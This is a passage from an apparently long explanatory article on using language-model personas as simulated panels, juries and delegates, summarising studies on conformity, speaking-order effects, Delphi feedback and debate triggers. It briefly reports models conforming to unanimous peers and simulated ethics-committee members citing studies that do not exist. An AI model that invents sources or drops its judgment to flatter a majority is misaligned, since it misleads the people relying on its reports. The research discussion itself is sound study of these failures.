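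The other comparison uses America in One Room, a 2019 event at which 526 US voters discussed policy. In *Before You Poll with LLMs*, Wali and Tayyab (2026) built a persona for each voter from 13 attributes and asked it 72 questions from the event's survey, before and after it read balanced briefing material. Five of the questions concerned people in the opposing party. The real voters' hostility on these fell by 0.21 points on a scale of 0 to 10 after the event.

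All five models got this wrong. GPT-5.1's personas became 0.50 points more hostile. Those of Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B moved in the right direction but five to seven times too far, and DeepSeek V3's barely moved. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and three of them simulated only 100 of the voters. GPT-5.1 did better on policy questions. Its personas moved in the opposite direction to people on 12 of those 47 questions, compared with 4 of the 5 about the other party.

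Wali and Tayyab think the errors arise because stereotypes override the briefing. To support this, they asked personas about their own party and the opposing one by name. GPT-5.1's personas grew more critical of the other party and much less critical of their own, while Gemini's did the reverse. This is consistent with each model having a different stereotype of a partisan, though the researchers accept that behaviour alone can't establish the mechanism.

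Another of their results is more troubling for simulating persuasion. When they replaced the briefing with encyclopedia articles about pasta, gardening and chess, hostility fell by 0.75 points in both GPT-5.1 and Gemini. These articles, unrelated to politics, moved the personas more than three times as far as the whole event had moved people. As in the Korean monologues, an agent's answer can shift a lot just because its prompt is longer, and the study has no run that only repeats the question to show how much.

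The personas only read the briefing, while the real voters also talked in moderated groups and heard experts. The failure still bears directly on separate voting, because a designer who sends each judge background material before a private vote is doing what this study did. In an exploratory test that added other agents' responses, GPT-5.1's error shrank from 0.50 to 0.17 points, but Gemini's shift grew from 6.5 to 18 times the human shift. Exchanging responses can offset a fault in the personas or amplify it, and a designer can't tell which without comparing them with real people.

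### Trained stand-ins and hung juries

Most of these agents were general-purpose models with a description in the prompt. Training on real people's contributions works better, at least for a narrower task. Jarrett and colleagues took recorded sessions of AI mediation, replaced either one person's critique of the draft statement or everyone's with critiques from a model, and looked at how the revised statement changed.

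They consider a representative good if the group ends up with an equally acceptable result, even if the representative uses different words. One participant, for example, had warned that a severe wealth tax would drive rich people off "these islands". The larger trained model wrote that the tax should not be so severe as to make people leave the country, which would have the same effect on a revision. A smaller trained model wrote only that it agreed and that the statement captured the nuances.

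When trained models wrote the critiques in place of participants, even for the whole group, the predicted approval of the final statement fell little or not at all. With untrained models it fell significantly. This is the best evidence that a simulation can take people's place in a group procedure without changing the result. But the participants still wrote their own opinions, and a second model, not the participants, estimated how much each person would approve of the final statement. The mediator also tended to ignore unusual critiques, which makes it easier to replace any one person without noticeably changing the result. And since the participants never saw one another's words, the experiment did not test whether simulated people influence each other as real people do.

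Chuang and colleagues trained three small models on messages that people had written in their group chats. Training reduced the simulated groups' excessive convergence, bringing it closer to that of the matching human groups, including on topics absent from the training data. Individual agents still revised their opinions differently from people. Leike's design calls for this kind of training on recorded deliberations.

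Simulated groups can also fail to agree. *12 Angry AI Agents* (Ersoz, 2026) gave twelve agents the roles of the jurors in the 1957 film *12 Angry Men*, in which one juror gradually persuades the other eleven to acquit. Of 18 simulated trials, 17 ended without a verdict. Juries run on GPT-4o averaged about one vote change per trial, whatever their instructions. Juries run on Llama 4 Scout averaged two, or six when the prompt told the jurors to keep an open mind.

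Every juror's persona listed the arguments the juror was expected to raise, and in most of these trials it also included a starting vote. That resembles the one-line reminder that kept opinions from changing in the Korean rooms. Removing the starting votes led to only one acquittal in six trials, so the rest of the persona was probably enough to keep most jurors to their positions. A program also stopped each trial after three rounds of voting without a change, and it is hard to get twelve jurors to agree unanimously. Ersoz blames the deadlocks on how heavily the models were trained to behave well, but the study compared only two models, which differ in many other ways, and ran three trials per condition, so it can't establish that.

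The film also doesn't show how twelve real people would have voted, since a screenwriter decided when each juror would give way. The deadlocks do show that language models don't always rush to agree. If the modelled nurse's prompt lists her grievances and the sentences she is likely to say, she may hold out against everyone else in the building, and the assistant will have learned mainly how its designer wrote her prompt.

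## What makes a verdict better when the question is about values

Most experiments on panels score the verdict against an answer key, and replays of human discussions can at least compare it with what people did. The earplug message has neither a key nor a record. To say whether the neighbours should talk first or vote separately, the assistant's designer has to decide what would make one verdict better than another. At least four standards are reasonable:

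- The verdict matches what the real people would decide after deliberating together. Leike's proposal to check simulated mini-publics against real ones uses this standard.
- Each modelled person would endorse, on reflection, the vote that their model cast.
- The people affected by the verdict accept it.
- The verdict stays the same when the speaking order, the panel's members or the wording change in ways that should not matter.

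### One panel under four standards

The five modelled neighbours voted three to two for posting the message when polled separately. Discussion changed the student's and the caretaker's votes, which made the result four to one against. Suppose the designer now checks both verdicts with the real neighbours (all figures are invented).

The five real people meet for an hour. The nurse is visibly upset, and they vote four to one to hold the message back. A week later, the designer privately shows each of them how their model voted before and after the simulated discussion. The student and the caretaker reject the second vote. They feel sorry for the nurse but still think the message was fine. They gave way in the meeting because she was in the room. The designer also asks all forty households which outcome they could accept, and reruns both procedures twenty times with new speaking orders and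 slightly reworded personas.

| Standard | Separate votes (post) | Discussion (hold back) |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the real panel's decision | No | Yes |
| People who endorse their model's vote | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Households that accept the outcome | 29 of 40 | 36 of 40 |
| Reruns that give the same verdict | 17 of 20 | 12 of 20 |

Discussion does better on the first and third standards, and separate voting does better on the other two. Part of the difference comes from the voting rule, since an assistant that averaged the five separate ratings would also have held the message back.

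Each standard has a weakness. A simulation can match a real panel by reproducing its members' deference. Private endorsement avoids this, but it depends on what people read and how long they think. Acceptance depends on whom the designer counts, since the eleven households that reject the message may include everyone who works nights. People may also accept a vague outcome that settles nothing, as critics of the Habermas Machine fear. Stability can't show that a procedure's verdicts are good, because a panel can return the same bad verdict every time, though instability can be a reason to doubt the procedure. Stability is also the only one of the four standards that a designer can check without asking anybody.

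### How easily a moral verdict changes

Separate judgments are less stable than the example suggests. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) gave four models 2,939 dilemmas from "Am I the Asshole?", a Reddit community where people describe a conflict and ask who was at fault. Small edits, such as removing a sentence or changing the weather, altered 7.5% of verdicts. That is within the models' ordinary variation, since 4 to 13% of their verdicts changed when they were simply asked again. Retelling the events from another point of view or without the community's jargon altered 24.3%.

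The form of the question mattered even more. In a smaller test, only 35.7% of verdicts stayed the same across three ways of asking. One of the three gave the model only the story and let it reply freely, and another model then sorted the reply into a category. Two people doing the same sorting agreed only 66% of the time, so some of the apparent instability comes from the sorting. But the structured ways of asking produced the same verdict only 67.6% of the time.

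When models discuss a dilemma, the order in which they speak can change the verdict. In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) had GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash assign blame in 1,000 dilemmas that had divided the same community. In simultaneous discussion, two models answered independently, read each other's verdicts and explanations, and answered again, stopping when they agreed or after four rounds. The table gives percentages of all 1,000 dilemmas.

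| Pair | Agreed at once | First-named model changed its verdict | Second-named model changed its verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude and GPT | 66.1 | 28.2 | 3.1 |
| Claude and Gemini | 53.0 | 34.1 | 33.3 |
| Gemini and GPT | 53.6 | 41.2 | 0.6 |

Gemini and GPT disagreed at first over 464 dilemmas. Gemini changed its verdict in 412 of them, and GPT in six. But when the models answered in turn, GPT conformed the most of the three. When Claude answered first and GPT second, they agreed within the first round nearly 90% of the time. In the reverse order they agreed that early only 40% of the time, less often than when neither could see the other's answer. Sachdeva and van Nuenen estimate that each model that had already chosen a verdict in a round multiplied GPT's odds of choosing the same one by 9.2. The multiplier was 5.2 for Gemini and 1.03, or almost no effect, for Claude.

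The speaking order could therefore decide which model's leanings prevailed. GPT's first answers blamed the other party, not the writer, in 79 to 85% of dilemmas, while Claude's and Gemini's did so in just over half. When all three spoke in turn, they nearly always reached a consensus. With GPT first and Claude last, the group blamed the other party in more than 70% of dilemmas, but this effect disappeared on the same dilemmas when Claude spoke second.

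The researchers ran each debate only once and acknowledge that newer models have overtaken all three. They added 15,000 debates with open models, in which DeepSeek-V3.2 rarely changed its verdict and did not follow earlier speakers. So the direction of the order effect depends on the model, and a designer would have to measure it again after every upgrade.

More recent models hold out better against a majority, but not always against a unanimous group. Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, had models rate 78 moral dilemmas from 1 to 7, read arguments from three copies of themselves with assigned positions, and rate again. With two copies against them and one on their side, the five more capable models became more confident in their first answer. When all three copies argued against it, GPT-5.4's probability of giving its first answer fell by 38 percentage points, about as much as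 in two small older models. Qwen-3.7-Max's fell by 13 points, while GPT-5.4-mini's rose by 25. If the modelled nurse is the only one who objects, she also faces a unanimous group.

A strong objection may also persuade less than a mild one. In another of Wang and Koch's tests, models closed 30 to 50% of the gap to an opposing view one or two points away, but only 7 to 24% when the view was at least four points away. Differences in argument quality explained little of this. If the nurse rates the message 1 and the caretaker rates it 5, he may discount her objection mainly because her view is so far from his.

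### Changing two members of an ethics committee

A test that changes the panel's members is harder to interpret, because sometimes the verdict should change. Zohny (2025), in *Simulating Ethics*, simulated a hospital ethics committee that had to allocate 32 ventilators among 58 patients. OpenAI's o3 played six members, each with a moral theory or a professional role. They made opening statements, answered one another, and voted by secret ballot on four policies.

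Zohny ran the committee twice. The second run kept four members and replaced a Catholic bioethicist and a care ethicist with a philosopher of duty and a legal adviser. Both committees voted four to two for the same policy, which ranks patients by their chance of survival and settles ties with a lottery weighted towards health workers and people from deprived areas.

Three of the four continuing members voted differently the second time, but the verdict looks stable, so a hospital that looked only at the final count would have missed these changes. In the first committee, the intensive-care nurse and the consequentialist wanted to allow doctors to take a ventilator from a patient who was getting worse and give it to another. In the second, both switched to the lottery after the legal adviser warned that reallocating a ventilator this way might be unlawful. The virtue ethicist switched from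 the lottery to a rule against ever reallocating a ventilator.

Some of those switches may be chance, since Zohny ran each committee only once. Rerunning them with the same members would have shown how much votes vary by chance. The members also cited some studies that do not exist. In the Uehiro Oxford Institute's *Press Replay on Ethics*, Zohny describes the system as a laboratory for exploring disagreement, not an oracle. That use requires much less of the simulation, since a real committee can check whether the legal warning is correct before acting on it.

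### When a judge disagrees with the rest

The nurse's rating of 1 is hard to interpret. The real nurse might resent the message as much as the rating suggests. Or the model might reflect a stereotype of an exhausted night worker, while the real nurse has an alarm that vibrates on her wrist and would rate the message 5. An assistant should correct a modelling error and respect a difference in values, but both look the same in the ratings.

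Under a majority vote, the message goes out whether she rates it 1 or 5, by three votes to two or by four to one. This protects the father from a faulty model, but it ignores how strong a real objection is. Under an average, the result is 3.6 if she rates it 1 and 4.4 if she rates it 5. The midpoint is 4, so her rating decides whether the message goes out. But the average still doesn't show that one person objects strongly, since ratings of 4, 4, 4, 3 and 3 also average 3.6, and nobody in that panel minds much. An assistant can tell the two panels apart by also looking at the spread of ratings.

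Discussion may erase the difference. If the nurse persuades the others to come down to 4 and they persuade her to come up to 4, it will look from the final ratings as if nobody ever cared. Simulated groups often agree more than human ones, as Shao found with the card puzzle, and the same happens when some of the questions are moral. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) ran groups of three copies of a small open model on questions about knowledge, values and safety. After twelve rounds, 94 to 99% of the groups that had disagreed at first were unanimous, compared with about 36% in a control without peers. On questions with a reference answer, when a two-to-one split ended in unanimity after three rounds, the group settled on the original majority's answer 73 to 83% of the time.

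The transcript will still contain the nurse's reason, which is an advantage over a bare rating, but only if the assistant reads the transcript and not just the final vote.

### Telling an error from a difference

*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) separates noise in human judgments, such as inattention or unclear instructions, from disagreement that comes from people's beliefs and experience. The second kind is common. According to *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), people disagreed about more than 30% of the examples in two collections of preferences between chatbot replies, and fewer than a quarter of those disagreements were purely mistakes. An assistant that treated every outlier as an error would discard many real differences between people.

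The most direct evidence is whether people stand by their judgment when they see it again. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) asked four annotators whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither, and to explain each answer. At least a month later, the annotators reviewed all 1,933 explanations, including their own, with the names removed. The researchers counted a label as an error if nobody who had given it still endorsed their own explanation for it.

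In one example, annotators compared a text saying that a newspaper insert might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents with the claim that inserts can cost as much as $5. One annotator saw a contradiction, but on review rejected their own explanation because the text gives only the lowest price. Two of the other three annotators accepted the explanation, so a majority vote among them would have kept a mistake that the first annotator had recognised.

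Annotators stood by 89% of their explanations. Removing the errors reduced the average number of different labels per item from 1.76 to 1.50, which left much of the disagreement in place. A designer could similarly show the real nurse several unsigned ratings with reasons, including her model's, and ask which she would endorse. Asking the model to review its own answer would be easier, but if the answer came from a stereotype of nurses, the review would probably repeat it. A person who withdraws a judgment about values may have changed her mind or given in to the others' reasons, so a withdrawal doesn't show that the first judgment was a mistake.

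If the real person isn't available, the pattern of disagreement offers weaker evidence. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) describes a statistical model that uses annotators' backgrounds to filter out noise while keeping disagreements that are systematic within a group. On artificial data, it recovered the right labels better than traditional methods of combining answers. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) proposes a test of whether a whole task behaves as if it had one shared answer or structured individual answers. The result helps determine whether to combine the judgments or keep them separate.

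These methods were built for people and can fail when the judges are modelled. If every modelled night worker objects to earplugs, the pattern may come from night workers or from assumptions about them built into the underlying model. Peng and colleagues found that digital twins tend towards stereotypes, so a consistent difference between simulated groups is weaker evidence that the groups really differ than the same result from real annotators. The designer can also check whether anything in the nurse's interview supports the objection, and can give the same interview to a model from another company. If the objection disappears with the second model, it probably didn't come from the nurse.

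A model's own explanation for changing its answer is less useful than it looks, because the model often seems to settle on the answer first and write the argument for it afterwards. Batra and colleagues made models answer right after reading their peers' messages, before writing any reasoning. In 49 to 65% of the cases where a model went on to change its answer, it already gave the new one at this point, compared with 13 to 35% in the no-peer control.

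### Signs of an unhealthy discussion

Another approach is to judge the discussion instead of the verdict. Pitre, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *A Diagnostic Study of Multi-Agent LLMs for Real-World Debates*, propose measures that need no answer key. Each agent states a position from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree) in every round, and another model scores its reasoning from 0 to 1. Four measures describe the process:

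- Engagement is the average size of the agents' changes of position, with well-reasoned changes counting for more.
- Responsiveness is how often an agent moves closer to the rest of the group, weighted in the same way.
- Influence asymmetry is high when the agents mostly move towards one member.
- Balance is high when agreement arrives gradually and low when it arrives all at once.

For balance, the program takes the spread of positions in each round, measured as a standard deviation, and calculates

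balance = 1 − (largest fall in one round / total fall)

with a further reduction if the spread keeps rising and falling. Suppose the neighbours' spread starts at 1.6 and reaches zero in the fifth round. If it falls by 0.4 every round, balance is 1 − 0.4/1.6 = 0.75. If it falls by 1.2 in the first exchange, balance is 0.25, a warning of premature consensus.

Two more measures describe the outcome: whether any agent would prefer a different final position, and whether the agents are more satisfied than when they began. To test the process measures, Pitre and colleagues told agents to misbehave in particular ways. Each measure changed most in response to the fault it was meant to detect. Balance, for instance, fell by 76% when the agents converged too early.

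The researchers then asked people which of two debates about city planning or politics was the better deliberation. Together, the four process measures predicted the majority's choice 70 to 75% of the time, while a model acting as judge matched it 56 to 63% of the time. Whether a debate had reached consensus predicted the choice only 51 to 57% of the time, where guessing would score 50%, so consensus is a poor sign of a good discussion.

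The 70 to 75% figure is less impressive than it seems, because annotators were told to consider engagement, responsiveness and fairness of influence, which are also what the measures count. It shows that the program can detect these qualities, but not that people would choose them unprompted or prefer the resulting verdicts. Tests on questions with known answers give the measures a little more support. When most agents were wrong at first, debates with high process scores reached the right answer 74% of the time, compared with 40% for debates with low scores. But accuracy levelled off or fell at the highest values of several measures, and the agents ran on GPT-4o and other models that are now old.

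For questions of value, the measures are also biased towards people changing their minds. Responsiveness is higher when people move towards the group, and engagement is higher when they move at all, so a nurse who rightly refuses to change her mind lowers both scores. An assistant could go back to the neighbours' first votes when the balance score is low. It shouldn't use the scores to choose between several discussions, since that would favour those in which the dissenter gave in with a well-written explanation.

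### Whose decision it is

Suppose a simulated panel passed all these tests and decided, exactly as the real residents would have, that nobody may play music after ten. A resident who loses out could still object that nobody had asked her. *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy* (Lazar and Manuali, 2024), a later version of *Can LLMs advance democratic values?*, explains why accuracy doesn't answer her objection. It names six things that make democratic decisions valuable. One is that many minds together can make better decisions, which an accurate simulation might preserve. The others are people's equal standing, their control over those who act for them, the chance to take part, the reasons losers have to accept defeat, and the chance to change one another's views.

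The point about losers is the most practical. People who have watched a fair vote and lost have a reason to go along with the result, even if they think it is wrong. Lazar and Manuali argue that someone who loses by a language model's verdict has no such reason, because nobody can inspect how the model reached it or rule out interference. They extend the argument to panels in which a model represents each voter, but it applies less strongly there, at least when the models vote separately. Each voter can then check how her own model voted, correct it, and count the other votes herself. If the models talk first and hers changes sides, she has much less basis for judging the result.

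Correcting the models would not restore the other values. Lazar and Manuali argue that people can't exercise civic virtue by delegating politics to an AI agent. They also think it matters how views change. If the student stops playing music late because he has talked to the nurse and seen how tired she is, they have worked something out together. If his model makes the same concession to her model, he has learned nothing about her, and he may resent a rule he supposedly agreed to.

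The reply is that no assembly could hear most of the questions a simulation would answer. For the small judgments Leike had in mind, the usual alternative to a simulated panel is to have a company's own staff decide. Lazar and Manuali concede much of this, saying that equality and authorisation matter far more when the state uses force than when someone chooses conversational norms for chatbots.

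If a shared error makes every simulated panel slightly too protective of the majority's taste, a million minor verdicts can add up to a policy that nobody chose. People could keep some control by deciding for themselves which questions go to a panel, how it counts votes, and who can appeal. The residents could settle those rules in one evening and then let the panel decide the individual questions.

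How much authority a verdict needs also depends on whom it binds. A rule about music after ten restricts all forty households, so they should make it themselves. The reply about the crying baby is the father's own message, and he may send it even if every neighbour would dislike it, so he needs only a good forecast of how they will take it.

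## Procedures that combine private votes with discussion

A designer can combine sealed votes with open discussion by having judges vote privately, learn some of one another's reasons, and then vote privately again. These procedures differ in how much each judge learns about the others, and when.

### Private answers and anonymous feedback

The oldest procedure of this kind is the Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, developed in the 1950s. Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, describe its usual form:

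1. Each expert privately writes an estimate and the reasons for it.
2. A facilitator circulates a summary without names, noting where the experts agree and why the outliers differ.
3. The experts privately revise their estimates, and the last two steps repeat until the answers settle.

Delphi keeps members anonymous to stop a senior or forceful one from dominating, according to *The Human-AI Hybrid Delphi Model* (2025). In an early application, published in 1963, seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs it would take to cut American munitions output by a set amount. Nobody could check the answer, so the experts' convergence did not prove they were accurate. Later experiments used questions with known answers. Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed them in 1999 and found that Delphi outperformed a plain combination of separate answers in twelve studies, did worse in two and tied in two.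 It outperformed ordinary discussion in five studies, did worse in one and tied in two. They found no consistent evidence that it outperformed other structured procedures.

Three rounds of Delphi with people typically take three to four months, and in some studies more than 90% of the participants dropped out. Modelled judges don't drop out. Lorenz and Fritz ran the method with panels of five personas. A GPT-5.1 panel estimated how likely criminals would be to succeed in building malware with AI help, and its estimates came within 5.0 percentage points of one human panel's on average. A second human panel differed from the first by 16.6 points. In another test, the panels' predictions of how well AI agents would do on security tasks correlated with the true scores at 0.91 to 0.98 for the two leading models. That test used a single round, so it supports the use of separate estimates but doesn't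 show whether feedback between rounds helps.

The feedback mostly made personas on the same model give more similar estimates. In a study of ransomware, they differed by 2.4 points per estimate in the first round and 0.5 points after feedback. Each panel ran on one model, and the gap between models fell only from 4.8 points to 4.4. Lorenz and Fritz therefore recommend judging uncertainty by the first-round spread and the disagreement between models, not the final spread.

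Feedback also failed to correct a shared mistake. The briefing gave the share of victims who pay a ransom and the amount those victims pay. Four of the five personas on each panel started their estimates from the product of these two figures, although the question was only about the amount. The researchers found the mistake by reading the personas' written reasons and reworded the question, after which the estimates recovered.

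Anonymity probably reduces conformity less in models than in people. Hu and Qu found that lines of text with no speaker swayed models about as much as named peers did, so a summary that includes "four of five approve" could still make them conform. A safer summary for the modelled neighbours would list each reason once and leave out the count.

The facilitator is another risk, because the judges see one another's views only through its summary. *Beyond Final Outcomes* (2026) includes a prompt that instructs the facilitator to keep every distinct point, merge only near-duplicates, and not rank anything or seek consensus. *Reasoning Jury* (2026), which uses open deliberation after private verdicts, hides the case from the moderator. A moderator that formed its own view of the case could suppress dissent by never giving the dissenter a turn.

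### Several small discussions instead of one

Another way to limit herding is to split the panel into groups that never see one another's messages, and then combine their answers. Navajas and colleagues found that this worked well for people in an auditorium, but only when they averaged at least three groups. Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues also averaged across groups in their chat-room experiments with models.

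The formula for effective votes shows what the separation preserves. Suppose the errors of nine judges correlate at 0.4 before discussion, and discussion raises the correlation to 0.8 between judges who talk to each other.

| Arrangement | Average correlation | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|
| Nine separate judges | 0.4 | 2.1 |
| Three groups of three | 0.5 | 1.8 |
| One group of nine | 0.8 | 1.2 |

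Only nine of the 36 pairs of judges are in the same group, so the average correlation rises by just 0.1. Each judge also reads two messages per round instead of eight.

Using separate groups also repeats the experiment. If two groups approve the earplug message and the third rejects it, the verdict may depend on how the judges were grouped. But if all nine judges run on one model that overrates politeness, all three groups will make the same mistake.

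### Giving confident judges more weight

A plain vote gives the same weight to a judge who is sure and one who is guessing. In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) have each agent state its confidence on a scale from 0 to 10 and train the others to take it into account. They also prove that the martingale result of Choi and colleagues, under which exchanging answers brings no expected gain, need not hold when agents use confidence in this way.

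Suppose an agent has a count of 3 for the right answer and 2 for the wrong one, so its belief in the right answer is 0.6. It reads one peer's answer, which is also right 60% of the time. It adds the peer's confidence, a fraction, to the count for that answer instead of adding a full 1. The peer's confidence is 0.8 when it is right and 0.4 when it is wrong.

- With probability 0.6 the peer is right, and the agent's belief rises to 3.8/5.8, about 0.655.
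- With probability 0.4 the peer is wrong, and the belief falls to 3/5.4, about 0.556.

The expected belief is now 0.615. In general, if *p* is the agent's old belief, *S* its total count, *W* the total confidence it reads and *q* the share of that confidence behind the right answer, then

new belief = (Sp + Wq) / (S + W)

which is higher than *p* whenever *q* is. The proof assumes that confidence goes with correctness, which tends to put *q* above *p*.

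Higher average confidence for right answers is not quite enough to guarantee the result, because *W* and *q* can vary together. If right answers had full confidence half the time and almost none the other half, while wrong answers always had a confidence of 0.49, the expected belief would fall to 0.599. The result holds if right answers are at least as likely as wrong ones to reach every level of confidence.

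The effect of bad calibration depends on its form. If the peer is 90% sure of everything, the expected belief stays at 0.6, so uniform overconfidence neither helps nor hurts. If the peer is more confident when it is wrong, with the 0.8 and 0.4 swapped, the expected belief falls to 0.585, and further rounds could lower it more.

Before training, small models' stated confidence is a poor guide to whether their answers are right. On hard questions, a right answer had higher stated confidence than a wrong one only 58% of the time for Qwen2.5-7B and 64% for Llama 3.1 8B, where chance would give 50%. Training raised both figures to about 75%. The table shows the percentage of right answers for five copies of each model, with five rounds in every debate.

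| Model and test | Vote | Plain debate | Debate with varied start | Debate with trained confidence | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, school mathematics | 90.8 | 84.7 | 92.0 | 91.0 | 93.2 |
| Qwen, academic knowledge | 76.4 | 72.7 | 74.3 | 76.9 | 76.9 |
| Qwen, hard science | 33.5 | 33.9 | 33.4 | 35.0 | 36.1 |
| Llama, school mathematics | 87.0 | 85.0 | 86.3 | 88.2 | 89.0 |
| Llama, academic knowledge | 71.1 | 68.0 | 68.7 | 72.0 | 71.3 |
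| Llama, hard science | 29.0 | 31.6 | 32.1 | 35.2 | 35.2 |

Trained confidence removed the harm that plain debate did on mathematics and academic knowledge. But its lead over the vote was mostly small, and it required extra training and five times as many answers. The training also led some agents to stop engaging with their peers, so Zhu and colleagues rewarded phrases such as "I agree" and "skeptical". Because of that reward, a transcript full of such phrases is poor evidence that the agents weighed anything.

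The neighbours' case has no answer key to train on, but a designer could instead train the modelled nurse's confidence on how often the real nurse confirms her model's votes. That would measure how accurately the model predicts her votes, not how strongly she feels, and a program that treated the two as the same would give extra votes to whoever is most upset. Weighting has a mixed record even with an answer key. In the study by Carro and colleagues, it helped panels of people but gave panels of models no significant gain.

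### Starting from different answers

Discussion can't spread a good answer that nobody has. *When Debate Helps* (2026) reports that debate gained more where the first answers more often included a right answer that the vote had missed. Zhu and colleagues try to supply right answers by drawing ten answers and keeping a set of five with as many different answers as possible. This raised the share of debates that began with at least one right answer from 79% to 91% for Qwen and from 74% to 90% for Llama. Making the models more random did not help, because it varied their wording more than their conclusions.

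As the table shows, starting debates with more varied answers didn't reliably produce better verdicts. On academic knowledge, these debates still scored about two points below the vote. One reason is that the selection favours rare answers. If eight of ten draws are A, one is B and one is C, the chosen five are three As, a B and a C, so A's share falls from 80% to 60%. Another reason is that one correct peer is seldom enough to lead an agent to the right answer. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, controlled how many of an agent's four peers were right. The agent answered correctly 14% of the time with one right peer, 61% with two and 89% with three.

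On a question of values, the same selection would overrepresent unusual opinions. It is useful for collecting objections before a discussion, but it is a bad way to choose whose votes to count.

### Talking only when the first votes split

Discussing every question costs money in extra tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) and gives the judges a chance to abandon good answers. A program can instead take private votes first and open a discussion only if they differ. Hao and colleagues did this with five copies of GPT-4o, an older model, on 4,900 academic questions. The first answers differed on 1,048 questions (21%), and only those got a second round.

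| Procedure | Right (%) | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 75.13 | 700 |
| Five votes | 76.22 | 3,500 |
| Five votes, then each agent reconsiders alone | 77.35 | 4,469 |
| Five votes, then agents see one another's answers | 77.18 | 4,522 |
| Five votes, then agents see answers and reasoning | 77.35 | 7,019 |

Discussing every question would have taken roughly 20,000 tokens per question if the unanimous ones had needed as many as the others, so the trigger saved a great many tokens. But the agents did just as well when they reconsidered alone. Compared with that control, sharing reasons corrected 107 majority answers and made another 107 wrong, while using 57% more tokens.

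Discussion works better when the models differ. *HCP-MAD* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) first puts each question to two different models and stops if they agree. If they disagree, they debate, and if that doesn't settle the question, more agents vote. On academic questions, the two models agreed immediately 80% of the time, and 92% of those answers were correct. The full system scored 86.3% using 1,977 tokens per question, compared with 86.4% using 3,951 tokens without the early stop. Going straight to the larger vote without a debate lowered the score to 83.6%, though it made almost no difference on harder science questions.

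A system can instead start a debate when a single model has low confidence in its answer, as in *Debate Only When Necessary* (2025) and the later system by Yoa and colleagues. On competition mathematics with Gemini 2.0 Flash, the later system scored 87.2% using about 1,100 tokens per question, compared with 86.4% and 5,200 tokens for a seven-way vote. *From Argument Components to Graphs* (2026) shows why the confidence threshold matters. In a task that classified how arguments relate, debating the 14% of cases with the lowest confidence corrected 84 and made 48 wrong, a net gain of 36. Debating all 2,407 cases corrected 249 and made 236 wrong, a net gain of 13.

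Neither trigger starts a discussion when everyone confidently makes the same error. In the system by Liu and colleagues, nearly half of the remaining mistakes were in answers on which both models agreed at once, so they were never debated. Five similar judges might all approve the earplug message, and then nobody would discuss it. A split vote is also a crude signal for questions of value. If only the nurse objects, a rule that requires a close vote gives her no chance to explain, so a very low rating from one judge should also start a discussion.

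### Delegates that people can correct

In all these procedures, the real nurse never learns what her model said. Habermolt, a public website that Low and colleagues launched in 2026, is meant to change that. An AI delegate interviews its user and keeps a written record of the user's views. The delegate looks through the open questions at intervals the user chooses, joins those it thinks it knows enough about, and writes an opinion on the user's behalf.

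Delegates can read all the opinions on a question and propose joint statements, but they don't converse. Each delegate ranks the statements, and the voting rule from the Habermas Machine picks a winner. When a new statement arrives, the program places it in the middle of every existing ranking until the delegates return. Users can edit their delegate's memory, opinion, ranking or statements at any time, and the program then recounts the rankings. A weekly email shows each user the recent action by their delegate that an AI judge rates most likely to misrepresent them.

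By May 2026 the site had 159 delegates and 2,404 opinions across 140 questions. Of the 91 users whose site-hosted delegates had submitted an opinion, only eight had revised one. Some of the others may have been satisfied and some may never have looked, but the figures don't show how many. A correction changes the delegate's memory and later opinions but leaves similar past opinions in place. The site also doesn't record whether a user is fixing a mistake or has changed their mind.

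Much in the delegates' opinions may have needed correcting. Opinions they wrote from memory resembled one another more than those written after an interview on the topic (average similarity 0.745 against 0.649). On one question, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same four words. Longer memories did not make opinions more distinctive. Only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the model's own views were filling gaps in its information about the user.

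Low and colleagues also compared ten ways of producing a joint statement on ten questions, with two AI models as judges. The site's own method produced the statements that best represented the delegates, but they were vague, scoring 2.2 and 1.5 out of 5 for how easy they were to act on. Statements from a single model told to be specific scored 3.9 and 2.9, but represented the delegates less well.

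In the father's building, the assistant should ask for a correction when it matters rather than rely on an edit button. Before the nurse's model is used to help settle a rule about noise, the assistant could send her the model's one-sentence version of her opinion and ask whether it is right.

### A protocol for nine judges

Procedures that combine private votes with discussion must specify whether to use the votes cast before or after it. *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026) offers evidence for using the first vote. Seven judges voting blind were unanimous on only 25% of items, but almost all disagreement disappeared after one round of debate. Most of this change came from reconsidering and seeing the others' verdicts, while the full debate, with reasons, added only 4.3 percentage points. Batra and colleagues found that, over repeated rounds, three debaters came to provide about as much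 independent information as one.

Discarding the second vote also has a drawback. *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate* (2026) calculates that always keeping the first majority would have prevented 251 right verdicts from turning wrong, but would have lost 804 corrections. A designer who can't tell whether a changed verdict is a correction or a new error should keep both tallies.

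The following protocol, an untested illustration built from the parts above, does so. Suppose the father wants a standing rule on whether his assistant, when it answers a noise complaint, may suggest something the neighbour could do, such as wearing earplugs.

1. The designer builds nine judges from interviews with nine residents, and runs three on each of three companies' models.
2. Each judge votes privately and gives a reason. The program saves this tally.
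3. The program forms three groups, each with one judge from each company's model and, where possible, both opinions. The judges exchange two rounds of messages within their group. In the first, each must give a reason that nobody in the group has mentioned.
4. Each judge votes privately again. *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (2026) cites several studies in which models answered differently once assured of privacy, so a public vote could hide objections.
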